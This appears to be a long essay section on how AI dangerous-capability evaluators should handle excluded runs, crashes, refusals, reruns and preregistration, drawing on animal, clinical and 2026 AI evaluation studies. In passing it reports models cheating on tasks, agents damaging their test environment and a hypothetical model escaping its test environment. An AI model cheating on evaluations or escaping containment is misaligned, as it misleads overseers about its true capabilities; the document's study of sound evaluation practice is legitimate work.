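Animal experiments are closer in size to a single evaluation task, because they often have only a handful of subjects per group. *Where Have All the Rodents Gone?* (Holman, Piper and colleagues, 2016) simulated experiments with eight treated and eight untreated animals, 10,000 times for each scenario. When the treatment had no effect, removing up to three animals at random left the false-positive rate at 5%, but removing the three that most weakened the expected effect raised it to 23%. In simulated experiments with extreme values, removing the extreme values that weakened the expected effect raised the rate from 4.7% to 46%.

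Losing animals at random instead made real effects harder to detect. When the effect was of the size that such experiments commonly report, experiments missed it 63% of the time with all 16 animals and 73% of the time after losing three at random. A greater chance of missing a real effect is the main thing to avoid when looking for a dangerous ability, though a psychologist worried about false discoveries might consider random losses fairly harmless.

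Larger groups protected the results against the loss of a fixed number of animals, but the effect still looked too large when Holman and colleagues selectively removed a fixed share, 20%, from each comparison.

Researchers compared the number of animals in the methods section with the number in the results for 522 stroke and cancer experiments from 100 papers. For more than half of the experiments, the papers gave too little information to tell whether any animals had been lost. In 53 experiments, animals were missing from the results, and the papers fully explained the loss in only 14. Nearly half of the 53 had lost at least a quarter of their animals.

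These figures are good evidence of poor record-keeping and much weaker evidence of bias. Reported effects were larger in experiments with unexplained losses than in those with explained losses, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Reported effects were largest in the experiments whose numbers matched, the opposite of what one would expect if visible losses were inflating results. Holman and colleagues could not rule out that some of the matching papers had left out animals without mentioning them anywhere.

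### Why clinical trials count everyone

Patients also drop out of clinical trials, and medicine has a standard way of handling this. A randomised trial assigns the new treatment by chance so that the two groups are similar at the start. If the analyst then excludes patients who stop taking their medicine or switch to another, the groups may no longer be similar. For example, if the frailest patients stop taking a useless drug because of its side effects, those who stay on it are healthier on average than the placebo group, and the drug appears to work.

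An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by counting every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever treatment they actually took. A per-protocol analysis counts only patients who followed the plan. In a trial meant to show that a new treatment is better, intention-to-treat is usually the cautious choice. Patients who abandon their assigned treatment tend to make the two groups' results more alike, which makes it harder for the drug company to show a benefit.

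A non-inferiority trial is instead meant to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a stated margin, perhaps because the new one is cheaper or easier to take. The company then wants the groups to look alike, and counting everyone can make their results more similar.

Suppose the existing drug cures 80% of patients, the new one cures 68%, and the margin is 10 points. The new drug is 12 points worse and should fail. Now suppose a quarter of the patients in each group switch to a third treatment that cures 70%. The cure rates become 77.5% and 68.5%, and the gap shrinks to 9 points. In a trial large enough to make chance negligible, the new drug passes. If every patient had switched, the two groups would have had the same cure rate, and the trial would have provided no evidence about either drug.

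Dropping patients who did not follow the protocol does not solve this, because they usually differ from the other patients. Analysts of non-inferiority trials therefore often report results both with and without them, and treat a disagreement as a warning. Agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both results can be wrong in the same direction.

Including every patient in the analysis also requires knowing every patient's outcome. Researchers have a result for a patient who stops taking a drug but returns for the final examination, but not for one who moves away without leaving an address. Refusals are more like the first case, because the evaluator has a complete record of what the model did, while crashes are more like the second, because the outcome is unknown.

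### Where the comparison with AI evaluations holds

A developer who wants to show that a model is safe usually tries to show that it lacks an ability, or has no more of it than an earlier model. That makes the evaluation more like a non-inferiority trial than a typical psychology experiment. Suppose an old model succeeds in 30% of completed runs and a new one in 45%, and 27% of each model's runs crash at random. If the evaluator counts the crashes as failures, the measured rates are 22% and 33%, so the gain appears to be 11 points instead of 15, even though the evaluator excluded no runs.

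Capability evaluations most resemble experiments in psychology and biomedicine when they randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without help from an AI model. Some of those given the model will hardly use it. Counting them lowers the model's measured benefit, which favours the conclusion that it gives little help to someone planning an attack. Excluding them could bias the result in either direction, because they may be experts who don't need the model or beginners who don't know how to use it.

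Simmons and colleagues considered a false positive perhaps the most harmful error a scientist can make, because false findings persist in the literature and waste other people's work. In a safety evaluation, missing a danger is usually worse, but the same reasoning applies if the evaluator starts by assuming that the model is dangerous. A false positive is then a dangerous model declared safe, and discretion over exclusions makes it more likely, as it does in psychology. In the earlier example of 60 invented cyberattack runs and a 30% threshold, if the runs are independent, a model with a true success rate of exactly 30% would succeed 12 times or fewer in 5.7% of such evaluations, and 11 times or fewer in 2.9%. By the usual 5% standard, an evaluator could reject the assumption of danger with 11 successes but not with 12. An evaluator who saw 12 successes and reclassified one doubtful one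 as cheating could therefore declare the model safe.

Many evaluations estimate a success rate or a time horizon rather than test a hypothesis, so a false-positive rate of 43% or 61% has no direct meaning for them. Choosing an exclusion rule by its result still biases their estimates, however. Suppose that two defensible rules would both be right on average, each with a standard error of 6 points, and that the evaluator always reports the higher figure. If the two figures have a correlation of 0.9, because they share most of their runs, the reported rate will be about 1 point too high on average. That bias is tolerable, but the larger risk is a choice between rules that differ systematically, like those that gave rates from 20% to 45% for the 60 runs.

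Psychologists learned to distrust the practice of trying 15 versions of an experiment and reporting only the one that worked, because it misleads the reader. In capability testing, however, trying 15 prompts to find the one that gets the most out of a model is proper elicitation, since an attacker could do the same. A separate test set, like METR's, keeps this search from inflating the result, but it doesn't stop evaluators from distorting the result later through their choice of which test runs to drop.

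AI experiments also make it easy to try many versions. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, a human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The test covered 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question, treatment of outliers and other choices, and the results ranged from strong anchoring to its reverse. Because Vaccaro varied these choices together, the range does not show how much excluding outliers contributed. Researchers write their own prompts and measures in behavioural experiments like this one. Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarks less exposed to this variation because their tasks and scoring are fixed. Dangerous capability evaluations are probably somewhere between the two, since their tasks are usually fixed but the scaffold, prompts and treatment of anomalous runs often are not.

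Evaluators have a great advantage over psychologists and animal researchers because each run leaves a transcript, and often server logs. They can usually look there for a cause instead of inferring one from an odd score. A four-second reaction time doesn't show why the response was slow, and a missing mouse may have left no record at all. But the transcript normally also shows whether the model succeeded, so it is hard to decide whether to exclude a run without knowing if that will raise or lower the result.

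## Setting the exclusion rules before the runs

An evaluator who writes the exclusion rules before the first run cannot choose them by their effect on the score. Researchers call this preregistration when they also file the dated plan in a registry or with someone outside the project. Medical researchers adopted it first. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and, according to Vaccaro, now contains over half a million entries. Psychologists followed after the replication crisis. In 2026 several researchers preregistered experiments on AI models, and their papers show how well the plans worked.

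### What to fix in advance

The plan should begin with the number of runs per task. Without that number, nobody can tell whether runs are missing, and an evaluator who dislikes a result can add a few more runs.

The plan then needs to define an invalid run using evidence that others can check, such as an error in the server log. A useful test is whether a stranger with the same logs would sort the runs the same way.

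The plan should also name who will apply the exclusion rules and state what information they may see. An engineer can recognise a crash from the server log without knowing the score. Reviewers looking for cheating will usually see the outcome, so they should check failed runs as well as successful ones.

Reruns need a limit because an evaluator who repeats a task until a run finishes will favour short runs, which tend to succeed more often. With a limit, runs that never finish still appear as missing outcomes.

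No way of counting refusals or cheating is neutral, so the evaluator should choose one before the runs, when nobody knows which conclusion it will favour. In the earlier hypothetical example of 60 cyberattack runs, the way the evaluator counted four refusals decided whether the model reached the 30% threshold.

Finally, the plan should specify which calculation will determine the conclusion. Otherwise, an evaluator could see the results and then emphasize whichever measure is more reassuring, such as the average success rate or the number of tasks the model never solved.

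For those 60 runs, a clause might read:

> The evaluator will run each of the 10 tasks six times, with the model version, scaffold and token limit in Appendix A. A run is invalid only if the server log shows that a machine, network or provider error ended it before the model submitted an answer. An engineer who cannot see transcripts or scores will identify the invalid runs, and the evaluator will repeat each of them once. If the repeat is also invalid, the outcome is unknown. Two reviewers will read every valid transcript, whether the run succeeded or failed, and a third will settle disagreements. A run that used a method forbidden in Appendix B counts as a failure, and a run in which the model refused the task has an unknown outcome. If a reviewer finds a grading fault, the evaluator will correct it and regrade every run of that task. The evaluator will calculate the success rate twice,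 counting unknown outcomes first as failures and then as successes. The developer will add the extra safeguards if the higher figure is at least 30%. Any change to this clause will carry a date and list the results its authors had already seen.

The 60 runs included 12 clean successes, 33 clean failures, 6 crashes, 4 refusals, 3 cheats and 2 grading faults. Suppose that repeating the six crashed runs produces one success, three failures and two more crashes, and that both misgraded answers turn out to be wrong. The model then has 13 successes and 6 unknown outcomes, so its success rate is between 22% and 32%, and the developer must add the safeguards.

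This clause is deliberately cautious, and a developer may object that a faulty server and four refusals have triggered expensive safeguards. The developer can then make the server more reliable or supply a version of the model that does not refuse. People would learn something new about the model from either step, but not from changing the rule after the runs.

### Thirty-one choices and one template

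Vaccaro lists 31 choices that researchers can adjust in experiments with AI agents until they get the result they expected. They range from picking a model and wording its prompt to leaving pilot studies out of the paper. Five directly concern anomalous runs: how to interpret an unclear answer, what to do with refusals, what makes a response valid, when to query the model again and which outliers to remove. Others look like routine engineering, such as how many requests to send at once or how many tokens to allow.

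Such choices can change a result greatly. In Vaccaro's anchoring simulation, described earlier, scores for the 2,430 combinations ranged from below zero to above 1 on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed the effect and present them as a robustness check, even though most other selections would have given a different result.

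Part of that spread may reflect real differences, since some models may be more prone to anchoring than others, and some questions may trigger it more. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring.

Vaccaro's proposed template asks researchers to record the exact model version, the settings, the full text of every prompt and the limits on tokens, time and retries. They must state how they will handle malformed, refused or filtered responses and, if another model does the grading, its version and prompt. They also name the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it, and separate confirmatory analyses, which test a stated hypothesis, from exploratory ones, which are meant to find new ideas. They describe their pilot work and confirm that they have not begun collecting data.

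Vaccaro wrote the template for behavioural experiments. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could use most of it, but they would need to add rules for crashes, cheating and faulty tasks, which are much more common when an agent works for hours than when a model answers a single question.

### Objections to preregistration

Vaccaro argues that preregistration matters more when experiments are cheap, because researchers can try hundreds of versions while readers see only one. The argument responds to some economists who use language models as experimental subjects and see little point in preregistering work that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Registries for meta-analyses, which combine published studies, exist for the same reason, since anyone can reanalyse the literature almost for free. Long evaluation runs are expensive, but the argument still applies to them because recalculating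 their success rate under a different exclusion rule takes almost no work.

Planning takes time, and a strict plan may force researchers to report an analysis they later recognise as poor. Vaccaro accepts both drawbacks. Researchers may depart from the plan if they say so and explain why.

Another objection is that people can manipulate the system by trying many versions first and registering the one that worked. Vaccaro answers that they must also report their pilot work. This relies on honesty, as Vaccaro acknowledges, though lying on the record is riskier than staying silent. An outside evaluator's report would be easier to check than a developer's, because the developer can see how often the evaluator called its model, while nobody outside the developer has a similar record of its internal tests.

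Critics also worry about lost discoveries, since researchers often find important behaviour by accident. Under preregistration, researchers can still report such findings as exploratory and test them again under a new plan. In safety work, that label should affect how confidently people state the finding, not how quickly they act on it. If a model unexpectedly breaks out of its test environment, the evaluator should alert others immediately, even if the plan didn't cover it.

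Computer scientists often prefer to publish their code so that others can rerun the experiment. Vaccaro supports this but points out that published code reproduces only the final version of an analysis. A reader could use the code to confirm that an evaluator dropped 40 runs under the stated rule, but not to find out how many other rules the evaluator had tried.

### Registering before the model exists

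A researcher can search for a convenient result only on a model that is already available. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) base a procedure on this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. The researcher settles the method on current models, registers it along with a description of which future models qualify, and runs the deciding analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards. The description must be precise enough for a third party to tell whether a new model qualifies.

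Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The true share is taken to be zero because the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, models compared two days of a person's food diary and said which day had fewer calories. The later day is lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 configurations, which differed in prompt wording, randomness settings and whether the model judged items singly or in batches of ten. They counted a configuration as "hacked" if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

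They ran these configurations on 14 models, registered the plan on 25 March 2026, and then tested six newer models. The first of these, Grok 4.20, came out six days after the registration. Across all 20 models, the false result did not carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases with the reviews and 32 of 44 with the diaries, but most of those cases predate the registration. In the registered test, the false result disappeared in 6 of 7 cases.

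The procedure still removed at least 60% of the false results when Thomas and colleagues imagined a researcher who deliberately registered the most promising configuration. When they added real effects to the diary data, tests on the next model detected them about as often as a second measurement on the same model did. A researcher would have waited a median of about ten days for a new model.

The diary figures are less impressive than they look, because chance alone often reaches 53 out of 100. A fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 31% of sets of 100 tosses, so a result due purely to chance would fail to repeat on an independent second attempt 69% of the time, close to the 73% observed. Avoiding lucky results is still useful, but testing the same model on new diaries might have worked equally well.

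Evaluators of frontier models are well placed to copy the timing, because they can write their exclusion rules using transcripts from the last model and apply them to the next. But copying the rules for invalid answers would be a mistake. Thomas and colleagues retried each invalid answer once, dropped it if it was still invalid, and discarded results with more than half the answers invalid. Two of the 20 models had no usable results on the diaries. One of GPT-5.5's scores, 53.70%, can only come from 29 out of 54 answers, so 46 of the 100 diaries must have been dropped. In a dangerous capability evaluation, rules like these could leave a model untested just because it formats its answers in an unexpected way.

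### Whether researchers keep to their plans

The evidence from psychology on what preregistration achieves is mixed. Vaccaro cites early signs that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. The clearest contrast involves registered reports, which a journal accepts after reviewing the plan, before the results exist. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 44% of registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary articles. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas.

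Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record. *Preregistration in Practice* (van den Akker et al., 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but not fewer positive results or smaller effects.

Many researchers also depart from their plans without telling the reader. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies from a leading psychology journal and found only two with no deviations. Researchers disclosed every deviation in one study and none in nine. The changes mostly concerned sample sizes, exclusion criteria and statistical analysis. A registered plan is therefore of little use unless someone checks it against the final report.

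### How plans fared in 2026

The recent AI papers disclose their deviations, so readers can see what leads researchers to depart from a plan. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) tested a system in which AI agents choose a research question, carry out the study and write the paper. The plan called for five runs, not counting a pilot, and banned excluding or repeating any run after its result was known. After seeing the results of three runs, Fujimura amended the plan to count the pilot as one of the five and cancelled the last planned run. Fujimura's stated reason was that the pilot had used the same instructions, models and settings.

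Fujimura reported this as a deviation, and there is no sign that it made the system look better, since the pilot's paper had a largely negative finding. But the amendment replaced a run nobody had seen with one whose result was known, which the original rule was meant to prevent. In an evaluation with five runs per task, one such swap can change a task's success rate by 20 percentage points.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tests whether models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors. The paper lists each registered analysis beside the one performed. Of the 785 scores behind the main results, 540 came from a pilot, although the registered plan barred pilot data. Gringras also did not carry out a registered check of the main grader, an AI model, against physicians. On the only seven responses scored by both, the AI grader's average was 1.43 on a scale where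 4 is the worst omission, while the two physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. Seven responses are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that the missing check mattered.

In the same study, the result for one model depended on a single exclusion rule. GPT-5.2 sometimes returned no text, nearly always because it had used up its token limit. Gringras had registered a plan to exclude these empty responses, but gave them the worst score in the main tables and reported the results both ways. GPT-5.2 withheld more from patients than from doctors, by 0.41 points, when the 18 empty responses were excluded, but more from doctors, by 0.52 points, when they were included, because 17 of the 18 were replies to doctors. Including them is reasonable because an empty reply is useless to the person who asked, and excluding them is reasonable because they may show only that the limit was too low.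 Because the plan was registered, readers know that Gringras chose exclusion before seeing the data.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, were stricter in the last of four studies on how prompts and settings affect a model's score. Their plan required them to record hashes of the exact requests before the first call on a set of questions reserved for replication. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. They did not record the hashes before the first call, so they presented every result of that study as descriptive, not as a test of a hypothesis.

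That seems severe for a procedural slip, and Xu and Chen were more lenient in the first three studies, where they logged deviations but kept their confirmatory results. During the second study, their account balance ran out and the hosting company shut down their machine partway through a test. They restarted the test from scratch on a different machine. Their plan covered a change of hardware, so they repeated 900 calls per model and got identical output. They also noticed, only after seeing the results, that one rule in their plan could be read two ways. They chose one reading, which changed a verdict from inconclusive to failed, and reported the totals under both.

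These cases suggest that evaluators should judge a deviation by whether the results could have influenced it. A machine that shuts down for lack of funds would have done so regardless of the model's scores. But someone who reinterprets a rule or adds a pilot run after seeing the results may be influenced by them without noticing. In that case, reporting the result with and without the change shows readers how much it mattered.

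### Leaving room for elicitation

The main problem with fixing everything in advance is that good elicitation depends on the model. A new model may need a different scaffold, more tokens or a prompt that nobody would have thought of before using it. An evaluator who must use last year's settings may conclude that the model is weak when the settings only needed a small adjustment.

Using separate sets of tasks for development and testing solves much of this problem. The evaluator can adapt freely on a development set, as METR does, then freeze the prompts, scaffold and limits before running the test set. The evaluator can write the exclusion rules and the calculation that will decide the result into the plan at the start, and fill in the settings at the freeze. Xu and Chen divided their questions similarly, using 40% to search for better prompts, 20% for replication and 40% for the final test.

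A staged plan can also specify how early results will change later steps. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who promises to lengthen the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and to use harder questions if it is above 90%. An evaluator might promise to double the token limit if more than a tenth of the development runs reach it. The adjustment then depends on results, but follows a rule that everyone could see beforehand.

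Evaluators discover some faults only after freezing the plan, and testing on a separate task set does not always reveal them. Xu and Chen began their work after an apparent improvement in a model's score had held up on a second set of questions. A later audit found that the testing program had sent the model the reference answers with every call, on both sets. Evaluators who find such a fault should fix it even though the plan is frozen, record the change in a dated amendment, and repeat every affected run, including successful ones.

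Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, describes a practical way to track amendments. Zhang stored the predictions, prompts and pass criteria in a file with its own hash, and an automatic check blocks any edit that does not match the hash. If a flaw turns up later, Zhang creates a new version, flags the change in the results and leaves the original in place.

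Hashes could also help evaluators who cannot publish their plans because the plans describe dangerous tasks. They can publish the hash before the runs and later show the full plan to a trusted reviewer, who can confirm that nobody has altered it. Someone could still prepare several plans and reveal only the convenient one. Thomas and colleagues note that some registries block near-duplicate plans or make every plan public after a set period. A government institute that held evaluators' plans in confidence could block near-duplicates without disclosing any of the plans.

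Evaluators may still find a much better prompt after the test runs. They should treat the higher score as a warning and can report it as exploratory, but they should confirm it on new tasks.

New tasks are scarce, however, especially the long ones that matter most for the latest models. If METR divided its 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the proportions Xu and Chen used, it would have about 12 left for the final test, or 72 runs at six runs per task.

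## Crashed runs, broken scaffolds and reruns

An evaluator with only 72 runs on the longest tasks has few to spare, so the obvious response to a crash is to repeat the run. That is fair if faulty equipment caused the crash, but if the model caused it, a rerun gives the model a second attempt at a task it had failed. The evaluator therefore has to find the cause, but the log often shows only how the run ended.

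### Finding the cause of a failure

The simplest way to decide whether a failed attempt should count is to look at when it failed. In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 12 jobs in running computer systems, such as restoring power to a server or recovering a database. If a machine failed to start or the agent's software failed to load, they repeated the attempt without scoring it, because the agent had not yet done anything. Once the agent could act, they scored every attempt, including those that ended abnormally. This rule leaves little room for dispute, but it is harsh on agents that lose their connection halfway through a job, because they get credit only for what they had finished by then.

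Comparing the runs that failed with those that did not helps explain later failures. In the experiment where Qwen3.8 lost 46% of its runs, Lin and colleagues ran each of five models with two scaffolds, one from the model's own family and one that all five shared. Qwen3.8 lost 45% of its runs with its own scaffold and 48% with the shared one, while the Claude, GPT and GLM models lost none with either. The scaffolds therefore probably did not cause the failures, and the most likely cause is the service that hosted Qwen3.8. The model may still have contributed, since a model that sends more or longer requests is more exposed to an unreliable host.

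Evaluators can also run a solution they know to be correct. If it crashes too, the equipment or the task is at fault. *Benchmarks as Software* describes how Terminal-Bench's maintainers used this check when they repaired the benchmark. Where a task had too little time, memory or processing power, they raised the limit to at least about 1.5 times what the known solution and the grader needed. Without a margin, a correct solution will sometimes fail on a busy machine.

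Once evaluators find a fault, they should look for it in every run, whatever its score. *Async-RBench*, which tests how agents handle results that arrive while they are still working, is a good example. Reviewers checked 405 randomly chosen runs by hand, agreed with the automatic grader on 96.6% of the scored items, and traced all the disagreements to infrastructure failures. The team then searched every model's records for the same kinds of fault, fixed the environment and repeated all the affected runs.

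### Timeouts and exhausted memory

Timeouts are common enough to decide a comparison between agents. *Benchmarks as Software* analysed failed Terminal-Bench runs and found that more than half had ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% for agents using Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% for those using Claude Code. Under the normal time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one scaffold than with another. When the agents had up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared, and a 30-point gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5. The gaps shrank because, with the slower scaffold, the models had mostly run out of time on tasks they could do.

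How to count a timeout depends on what the evaluation is meant to find out. If a company wants to know which agent finishes more work in an hour, a timeout is a failure. If a government wants to know whether a model could carry out an attack, a timeout after an hour is only weak evidence that it couldn't, because an attacker can wait. The evaluator can then extend the limit and let the run continue from where it stopped. This is fairer than starting again, which would give only the slow runs a second attempt. Extending the limit treats all runs the same way, since those that finished in time would also have finished under the longer limit.

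Some timeouts happen because the agent spent its time waiting for an overloaded service. Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a separate "working limit" for this problem. According to UK AISI's *setting limits*, this limit excludes time that a run spends waiting for a connection to the model or for other shared resources. Evaluators who use it don't have to guess how much of a timeout the provider caused.

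Other timeouts have two causes. *Accelerate Bench*, whose tasks ask agents to speed up scientific programs, describes a program that took 11 minutes with its default settings and 1.5 seconds when the agent set it to four threads. By default, the program detected all 192 processors on the host machine, although the task allowed it only four. If that run had timed out, the evaluator could have blamed the machine's misleading configuration or the agent's failure to check it.

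Running out of memory raises the same difficulty. *Accelerate Bench* counts it as the agent's failure, which is reasonable because every task has a fixed memory limit and staying within it is part of the job. In one Terminal-Bench task, however, agents ran out of memory because their parallel software builds used every processor they could see. The Chinese company Z.ai fixed this by making fewer processors visible to the task. It also installed a system package whose absence had been crashing the agent. *Benchmarks as Software* reports Z.ai's finding that such repairs to the environment raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9% without changing the tasks' instructions. An out-of-memory error is therefore good evidence that a model can't do a task only if a correct solution fits comfortably within the memory limit.

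### Agents that break their own environment

An agent with full control of a computer can disable the network it depends on or delete the data it was supposed to save. Gao and colleagues count such damage against the agent. An agent that cuts off another machine loses the points for every check that needs that machine, and if the damage stops the grader from running, the attempt scores zero. If these attempts were excused as equipment failures and rerun, a reckless agent would get more attempts than a careful one.

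Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have good reason to copy the rule, but they should also record what the agent broke. Suppose an agent told to steal a file from a server crashes the server instead. It has failed the task, but it may also have shown that it can disable a server, and a score of zero would hide that.

Sometimes the model's provider ends a run. In *Accelerate Bench*, Anthropic's safety filters stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs after flagging them as cybersecurity or biology content. Claude Code would normally have passed the flagged requests to an older Claude model, but the evaluators' gateway sent every request to Opus 5.5, so the runs ended. Counting them as failures gave Opus 5.5 a score of 59.4%, compared with 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. Letting the older model finish the runs would have shown what a customer gets. Neither approach shows what Opus 5.5 could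 have done without the filters, so for a dangerous capability evaluation the three outcomes are unknown.

### METR's three kinds of failure

METR's 2024 guidelines sort failures by how easy they are to fix, regardless of what caused them, because a determined user or someone who stole the model would fix the easy ones.

- Spurious failures disappear after a bug fix, a better scaffold or a little training, and the same fix works on almost any other task. All bugs belong here, and so do refusals.
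- Real failures have no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn what it lacks. An agent that forgets its goal partway through is an example.
- Trade-offs have an easy fix on the task at hand, but the fix may cause trouble on other tasks.

A failure caused by running out of tokens can belong to any of these categories. If the evaluator set the wrong limit, the failure is spurious. If the agent ran out because it checked every step so carefully, the failure is a trade-off, because telling it to hurry could cause mistakes elsewhere. If the agent sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will need, the failure is real, because no single correction would help.

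METR suggests several signs that an agent's bad habit is spurious. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct it, and it should recur, mostly in the same direction. For example, the agent might always assume tasks are easier than they are, rather than erring both ways. Some apparent bugs are harder to classify. METR counts a browser's failure to display one particular web page as a trade-off, because a fix made only for that page would tailor the tool to the test.

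Evaluators first fix all the spurious failures on the development tasks and try to reduce the others. They may stop after dealing with the five most important causes, even if new kinds of failure keep appearing. On the test tasks, they leave real failures as they are but correct spurious ones by rerunning the task, patching the fault or counting the run as a success. They can treat trade-offs as spurious too, or fix them on the development tasks and accept whatever failures remain on the test tasks.

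The three ways of correcting a spurious failure can give very different results. Suppose two models each succeed 30% of the time when nothing breaks, but 20% of the second model's runs crash at random. If the evaluator fixes the fault and reruns the crashed runs, both models score about 30%. If the evaluator counts the crashes as successes, the second model scores 44%. Patching should also give about 30%, provided the person who patches the fault does none of the model's work.

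When METR published the guidelines, it had not tested whether failures fall into these three groups. Misclassifying a real failure as spurious can turn it into a success.

### The rule on discretion

METR's rule that discretion over exclusions and reruns must not lower the total score suits an evaluator who wants an upper limit on how dangerous a model might be. If the evaluator resolves every doubt towards a higher score and the score still falls below the threshold, nobody can object that crashes hid the danger. But the threshold must also have been set for scores produced this way. If it was based on ordinary scores, a developer can reasonably complain that the comparison is unfair.

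The same rule overstates ability in comparisons between models. In the example above, the second model appears 14 points better only because its equipment crashed more often. Trends over time could be distorted too. Outside testers often use new models through unfinished interfaces, which may crash more, so a rule that turns crashes into successes could make each new model look like a bigger advance than it is.

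A score can also fall after a repair without any gaming, although the guidelines treat a significant drop as evidence of it. In one Terminal-Bench task, a broken setup had left the grader without the correct output to compare against, so it accepted wrong answers. According to *Benchmarks as Software*, the average pass rate on that task fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair. Chance can lower a score too. If an outage affects 100 runs and the evaluator repeats them all, the number of successes will fall about half the time. With a true success rate of 30%, a drop of six or seven would be unremarkable. Whether the evaluator treated successes and failures alike is therefore a better test for gaming than whether the score fell.

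METR's current practice is less one-sided than its 2024 rule. It still restarts runs when the infrastructure breaks, but it also makes decisions that lower the score, such as marking GPT-5.6 Sol's successful cheating as failure and keeping the lower of its two estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These choices suggest METR now wants an accurate estimate more than an upper limit.

### How agent benchmarks handled reruns in 2026

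Several agent benchmarks published in 2026 have detailed rules for reruns. They mostly measure how well agents do useful work, and none tests for dangerous capabilities, so a score that is too low is a less serious error than it would be in a test that did.

*Accelerate Bench* has one of the fullest accounts of what happened to each run. For the first version of the benchmark, it lists 768 scored runs, 349 lost to infrastructure and grading faults, and 78 others that went unscored. Of those 78, 13 were interrupted runs that the team later resumed, scoring only the resumed versions. The other 65 were eligible for scoring, but the team had more than three runs for those tasks and counted only the three most recent.

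Counting only the most recent runs has the advantage of selecting them without regard to their scores. But anyone who ordered an extra run after a disappointing result would push an older result out of the total, so the rule is safe only if the people who schedule runs cannot see the scores. In the second version of *Accelerate Bench*, the team removes this risk by choosing each replacement run in advance and using its result whatever it is.

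Resuming an interrupted run instead of restarting it keeps the agent's progress and makes long runs less likely to disappear from the results. However, *Accelerate Bench* gave resumed runs a new eight-hour limit, so an interrupted agent could get more time than an uninterrupted one. In an earlier set of 91 resumed runs, the median total time before and after the interruption was 2.9 hours, but 10 runs exceeded eight hours. Giving each resumed run only the time it had left would have been fairer.

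*Benchmarks as Software*, the Terminal-Bench analysis that set aside about 27% of trials, kept a run only if it had passed, finished with a wrong answer or timed out. That rule is sensible for a study of why agents fail, which was the paper's purpose, but it would be risky for scoring because it would automatically exclude any run with an unfamiliar ending, including a crash that the agent had caused. If evaluators instead exclude runs using a list of recognised equipment faults, a run stays in unless someone can show that one of those faults occurred.

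*Async-RBench* allows exactly one valid score for each planned run, so evaluators can't choose among valid attempts. It planned 600 runs per agent for each of two ways of delivering results. A rerun replaces the attempt it repeats and uses the same task, model and settings. An attempt still counts if the agent uses up its budget. If some planned runs have no valid score, evaluators must report how many runs the published average includes.

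Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, explains why only runs that fail because of infrastructure should be repeated. Rerunning tasks because the agent answered poorly would turn the test into a search for its best attempt and raise every score. The benchmark's software records how many attempts each result took and why the earlier ones failed. It then reports the scores with and without the reruns, which is especially useful because readers can see how much the reruns changed the result.

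Evaluators also need to be careful about retries within a run. Lin and colleagues let their software resend a request after a brief connection error, but never repeat an action with outside effects, such as issuing a refund. The first refund might have gone through before the connection dropped. In a simulated cyberattack, a command repeated by the test software could likewise damage the target or alert its defenders, and evaluators would wrongly attribute those effects to the agent.

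The *Async-RBench* rule is probably the best of these starting points for a dangerous capability evaluation, because it fixes the number of results in advance. It needs a cap on reruns, and any result still missing at the cap should count as an unknown outcome. Scoring missing attempts as zero, as Gao and colleagues do, would make a dangerous model look safer.

### What selective reruns do to a score

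If an evaluator repeats only the failures, the reported success rate rises even though the model has not changed. With a true success rate p and up to k reruns after each failure, a task counts as solved unless all k + 1 attempts fail:

reported rate = 1 − (1 − p)^(k+1)

If the true success rate is 20% and an evaluator reruns each failure up to twice, counting any success, the reported rate is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. An evaluator who distrusts successes can make the opposite error by counting a success only if it happens twice, which lowers the reported rate to 0.2², or 4%.

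Few evaluators would repeat every failure or every success. The table shows some milder policies as well, and assumes that attempts are independent.

| Rerun policy | Reported rate when the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|
| No reruns | 20% |
| Repeat a tenth of all runs, whatever their result | 20% |
| Repeat a tenth of the failures once | 21.6% |
| Repeat half of the failures once | 28% |
| Repeat every failure once | 36% |
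| Repeat every failure up to twice | 48.8% |
| Repeat half of the successes once and keep the second result | 12% |
| Repeat every success once and count it only if both succeed | 4% |

Rerunning a tenth of the failures therefore adds less than two points to the score, which matters only close to a threshold. The distortion is serious when evaluators can find an excuse to rerun most failures, as they often can when runs last for hours.

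Rerunning failed runs without a limit has the same effect on the reported success rate as dropping them. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failure, including a failed rerun, the evaluator orders another attempt with probability f. The reported rate is then p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − f)], the same as if the evaluator had deleted a share f of the failures and kept every success. If p is 20% and f is one half, the reported rate is 33%.

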